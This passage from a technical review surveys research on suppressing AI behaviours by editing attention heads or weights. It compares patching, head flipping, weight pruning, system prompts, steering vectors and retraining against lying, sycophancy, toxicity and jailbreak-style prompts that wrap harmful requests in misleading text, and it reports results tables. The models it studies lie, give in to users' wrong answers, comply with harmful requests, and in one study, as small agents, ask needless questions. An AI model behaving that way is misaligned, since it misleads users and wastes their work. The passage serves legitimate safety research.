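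| Liu and Chen | Limit later neurons to their natural range and see whether the effect survives. |
| Li and Janson | When ablating, use the constant that does the least damage. |

Projection needs care because it can remove a patch's effect even if the patch used a normal route. In Grant and colleagues' own network, projection moves the patched state to the average of the two class A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A.

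Liu and Chen's test can be used with patches on whole heads because it checks later neurons, regardless of what was patched. In a lying experiment, a researcher would patch the heads with activations from an honest run and keep each later neuron within its range in honest runs with the same answer. If the model started lying again, the patch must have relied on activity that honest answering doesn't involve. If it stayed honest, the patch probably didn't work by pushing individual neurons out of range, but it could still have worked through an unnatural combination of normal values.

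## What else changes when the heads are patched, and do prompting or retraining work better?

Someone who only wants a behaviour to stop may not mind if a patch works through an unusual mechanism, but a practical fix has to meet other requirements. It must work on free text, where the model writes whole replies instead of choosing between "True" and "False". It must also leave other abilities intact. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) explains that an edit succeeds only if it changes the target behaviour and nothing else, so researchers have to test it with control questions. Finally, the fix can't depend on a donor run that already behaves well.

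Ordinary patching fails this last requirement. To suppress lying, it needs an honest donor run, which already gives the answer. To remove the influence of a user's opinion, a program would have to find and delete the opinion to make the donor prompt, and it could then show the user the model's reply to that prompt instead of patching. Patching is also harder in free text, because the token positions of the two runs no longer correspond once their words differ.

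### Interventions that need no donor run

A head adds zW, its projected output, to the residual stream. Several interventions replace this term with one that a researcher can prepare in advance:

| Intervention | What the head adds | What the researcher prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | z̄W | The head's average output over reference prompts |
| Rescaling | αzW | A factor α, negative to flip the sign |
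| Stored direction | (z + αθ)W | A direction θ, from averages over good and bad examples |

A developer can make any of these changes permanent by multiplying W by a number or adding a constant to the layer's output. The edited model then needs no second run. The developer still needs examples of the behaviour to choose the heads, but only once.

A permanent edit has the drawback of being active on every input. *Scalpel and Brush* makes this point about steering vectors, and it applies equally to a head set to zero. The edit also alters replies that were already good, whereas a patch from a matched donor run changes little when the two runs agree.

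### Flipping the heads for a concept

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, suppressed concepts by flipping the sign of the outputs of about 1% of a model's heads. To choose the heads, they recorded what each head writes to the residual stream over many prompts. They then took the vectors for a list of words, such as country names, from the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. A greedy algorithm added these vectors one at a time to reconstruct each head's output as closely as possible. They scored each head by the share of its output's variance that the reconstruction explained.

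Flipping the sign of a head's output, zW, changes the residual stream by −2zW, twice as much as zeroing the head. Later layers therefore receive the opposite signal instead of none.

To reduce toxic text from Mistral-7B, the team built a list of offensive words from the model's own replies and flipped the heads that scored highest for it. A classifier then counted toxic replies. The table gives the counts relative to the unmodified model, with the median of ten random sets from the same layers as a control:

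| Heads flipped | Web prompts: chosen heads | Web prompts: random heads | Engineered prompts: chosen heads | Engineered prompts: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (0.8%) | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 (1.6%) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 (3.1%) | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Flipping about 1% of the heads reduced toxic replies by only a sixth. Offensive words that the team had left out of the search also became rarer, so the effect extends beyond the words used in the search. But these counts don't show whether the replies were still fluent or useful.

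Basile and colleagues also measured side effects. When they flipped eight or more heads for country names, Mistral got noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country. It also got worse at other questions, though more slowly. They expected some of this decline, because questions with other answers may also involve countries. Flipping random heads had no significant effect.

In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, flipping 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 5 instead increased the number of target words, by more than 60% with 32 heads.

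The edits were less selective when the model classified images. Flipping 16 heads chosen for house numbers reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 40% of its normal level, perhaps because many signs contain numbers. But flipping 16 heads chosen for one set of satellite images also reduced traffic-sign accuracy, to 61%, and flipping heads chosen for textures reduced it to 72%.

Using a word list to identify heads suits behaviours that have distinctive words. Toxicity largely does, but a lie and an honest answer can use the same words, so this method would not identify the heads responsible for lying.

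### Partial removal

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested head removal as a defence against prompts that surround a harmful request with misleading text. They looked for heads whose outputs changed most in size when the misleading text was present, then narrowed the list by ablating candidates on training prompts. Zeroing the selected heads reduced harmful compliance on held-out prompts and left the model's behaviour on harmless instructions near normal.

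Scaling the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 instead of removing them had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads whose full removal mattered. A developer therefore can't count on halving the outputs to give half the benefit with fewer side effects. One possible reason is that the model either complies or refuses, so a partial change may shift it towards one without changing which it does. Gautam and colleagues regard even full ablation as a coarse edit.

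### The cost to justified corrections

Most tests of side effects check unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. But suppressing sycophancy is most likely to harm the closely related ability to change an answer when someone supplies good information. Shapira and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They zeroed individual weights that support sycophancy in the attention and feed-forward layers, not whole heads.

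Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss ℓ on a given reply by approximately

Δℓ ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

A positive value means that the reply becomes less likely. The selection had three steps:

1. Average this value over 512 sycophantic replies, half of them to a user who named a wrong answer and half to one who merely doubted the right answer. This is the weight's pruning score.
2. Average its absolute size over 512 neutral questions and general instructions. In each weight matrix, protect the 0.005% of weights with the highest scores.
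3. Rank the remaining weights within each matrix by pruning score, pool the rankings, and set the top 1,000 weights to zero.

The 1,000 weights are about one in ten million of those eligible. Neither set of examples contained claims from outside sources, so the search did not target the model's response to such claims.

On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Zeroing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect. The reduction also held for new wordings and for a dataset not used in the search.

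But the pruned models also responded less to justified corrections. The next table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of the answer it stated. In the rows where the claim was right, the model's first answer had been wrong.

| Claim | Llama, before → after pruning | Change | Qwen, before → after pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | −35% | 16.37 → 9.42 | −42% |
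| User names the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | −50% | 19.06 → 13.29 | −30% |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | −40% | 24.97 → 15.91 | −36% |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | −53% | 24.86 → 18.72 | −25% |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of correct information from a reliable source more than it reduced the influence of a user's mistake. Pruning was more selective in Qwen, but the model's response to reliable corrections still fell by a quarter. Both models could still infer the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples about as well as before, so they had not generally lost the ability to learn from the prompt.

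Shapira and colleagues also repeated the search using claims from reliable sources instead of the user's opinions. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as in the original search. By comparison, two sycophancy searches with different examples shared 85% and 70% of their weights, while a search based on recalling facts shared about 1% with the sycophancy search. Sycophancy and justified updating therefore depend partly on the same weights.

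Larger models show a similar pattern without pruning. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. In a test where the suggestions came from a credible source and some corrected wrong answers, the rates were 27% and 98%. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy simply because it rarely changes its answer.

Pruning had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy. The average rate of overly positive feedback on users' work went from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen.

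### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

It seems natural to look for the components that carry a behaviour and then edit those. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. They used causal tracing to score each feed-forward layer by how much restoring it recovered the right answer. They then edited the facts at different layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for changing a single feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by

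rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there, though they should be if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

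Scores varied little in this comparison, so tracing had little to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. The result also held when Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods and five goals, where a relationship would have been easier to detect. One of the goals was erasing a fact, which is the closest of the five to suppressing a behaviour. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

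They suggest this happens because an edit at one layer can override information that the model has gathered in others. Tracing shows where the information is in a normal run, but not where a change would be most effective. They tested edits to feed-forward layers on short factual prompts, using two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

Later work on facts supports the distinction. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) tested 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B, one at a time, and reports that nearly any module in any layer could learn the new fact through fine-tuning. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the ones that tracing identified, so they chose layers by testing edits directly.

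Wang and Veitch showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) that the problem also arises with behaviours and attention heads. They began with inference-time intervention, a method that adds stored directions to heads to make answers more truthful. It selects 16 of a model's 1,024 heads by how well a probe on each head separates truthful from untruthful answers. Each head's direction is the difference between its average outputs on the two kinds of answer. In Alpaca-7B, the selected heads clearly outperformed random sets of 16 on a score that rewards free-text answers for being both truthful and informative (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

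Wang and Veitch then trained the edit instead of computing it from averages. If z now stands for all the head outputs in a layer, the two versions are

stored: z → z + αθ

trained: z → z + (a · z)b

where training sets a and b, and b is zero outside the chosen heads. With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output projections throughout the model. But random sets of 16 often did equally well. Of 24 single heads that they tried, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

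The trained edit is only partly confined to the chosen heads, because the factor a · z depends on every head in the layer. Training also adds new information, whereas a patch can only insert outputs the model has computed itself. The result for trained edits doesn't contradict the patching experiments on deception and on misaligned fine-tunes, where random heads had much weaker effects than chosen ones. It shows that a successful trained edit is poor evidence that the model normally uses the edited heads. It also means that a developer who is prepared to train an edit may not need to find the right heads.

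Knowing where a behaviour is located sometimes helps. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small agents that ask unnecessary questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. In five model families, it found a direction in the residual stream that turned 72–100% of these questions into correct actions on held-out tasks. Random directions changed at most one case in 74.

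They then fine-tuned the models to act, with training either restricted to the layers where this direction worked or unrestricted. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted version met every criterion, while the unrestricted version damaged the model's ability to ask when a request really was ambiguous. In three other families the unrestricted version did better, and in the fifth the outcome varied between runs. The team wrote down two rules in advance to predict which version would do better, and both failed. These edits covered bands of layers, so the results don't show whether the same holds for individual heads.

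### Comparisons on the same questions

Shapira and colleagues compared pruning with two system prompts and a steering vector on the same questions. The "reflective" prompt asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and the longer "assertive" prompt tells it to value truth over approval. In the table, "gives in" is the percentage of held-out questions on which the model abandoned its correct answer. The other columns give accuracy on two general-knowledge tests.

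| Intervention | Llama: gives in | Llama: MMLU | Llama: TriviaQA | Qwen: gives in | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| 1,000 weights zeroed | 37.5 | 57.7 | 61.6 | 29.4 | 64.3 | 40.2 |
| Reflective prompt | 21.8 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 48.3 | 57.7 | 22.4 |
| Assertive prompt | 43.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 20.4 |
| Steering vector | 55.0 | 45.0 | 21.6 | 50.3 | 66.1 | 36.2 |

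The reflective prompt worked best in Llama but had little effect in Qwen, where pruning worked much better. Pruning was also more effective than the prompt when the user gave a reason for the wrong answer. Llama then accepted the wrong answer 89.7% of the time without an intervention, 79.2% with the reflective prompt and 55.4% after pruning.

The prompts and the steering vector lowered the knowledge scores more than pruning did. Some of the drop may come from how the models phrased their answers rather than from lost knowledge, since Llama's accuracy on the harder test, MMLU-Pro, did not fall under any of the interventions. However, both prompts reduced overly positive feedback, which pruning did not.

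Prompting and steering share the main drawback of pruning. When they made a model follow the user less, they also made it follow reliable sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the larger commercial models, 0.90 in the open ones).

System prompts can also make a behaviour worse. In Zavattari and colleagues' experiments, an instruction increased the work of a simulated supervisor in every run. Steering removed most of it, with 95% intervals between 59% and 94%. Unlike an edit that is always on, the steering was active only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another that the model was about to ask a question, so the agents still asked when they needed to.

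Retraining produced the largest reductions in sycophancy, although on different questions. Gautam and colleagues trained five models to process a prompt in the same way with and without a misleading suggestion. One version matched the attention weights of every head. The table gives results for that version, where "effect of the suggestion" is how much more often the model chose the suggested wrong answer than it did without the suggestion:

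| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Gemma-3-4B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the suggestion, held-out questions | 18.3 → 0.5 points | 43.6 → 0.9 points |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 66.4% → 68.0% | 58.4% → 59.0% |
| Agreement on a separate sycophancy test | 93.9% → 90.2% | 90.4% → 79.4% |

The training nearly eliminated the effect it targeted without harming general knowledge, but it carried over only weakly to the separate test. Training to match the model's written outputs instead of its internal activations was less effective on the held-out questions, leaving 78% of the effect on average across the five models.

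This kind of training can have other side effects. A version that matched feed-forward activations made Gemma-3-27B's replies sound more frustrated when a user kept rejecting its answers to maths puzzles, raising a judge's score from 4.50 to 5.91 out of 10. A model that learns to ignore suggestions may also ignore good ones, and none of these measures would detect that. Pandey found that retraining can also change a model's answers while largely preserving the internal signal that separates true claims from false ones.

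Fewer direct comparisons involve attention heads. In the 17-head study, the patch produced more safe answers than a system prompt, three examples or removing a steering direction, but it needed the base model as a donor. Genadi and colleagues found that steering heads and a system prompt reduced sycophancy on MMLU by about the same amount. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues showed that steering selected heads can change whole written responses, but they mainly compared their method with other ways of choosing heads. In Campbell and colleagues' study of instructed lying, the donor run used an honest prompt, and on scientific facts that prompt alone produced more correct answers than the patch.

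No one seems to have compared silencing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads with a system prompt, few-shot examples or fine-tuning on the same questions. It is also unknown whether silencing the heads would block good advice. They appear to carry a reference to whichever answer the user names, so they may be just as important when the user is right. Researchers could test this by giving the model the right answer, from a user or a textbook, to questions it gets wrong, and checking whether it still accepts that answer with the heads silenced.
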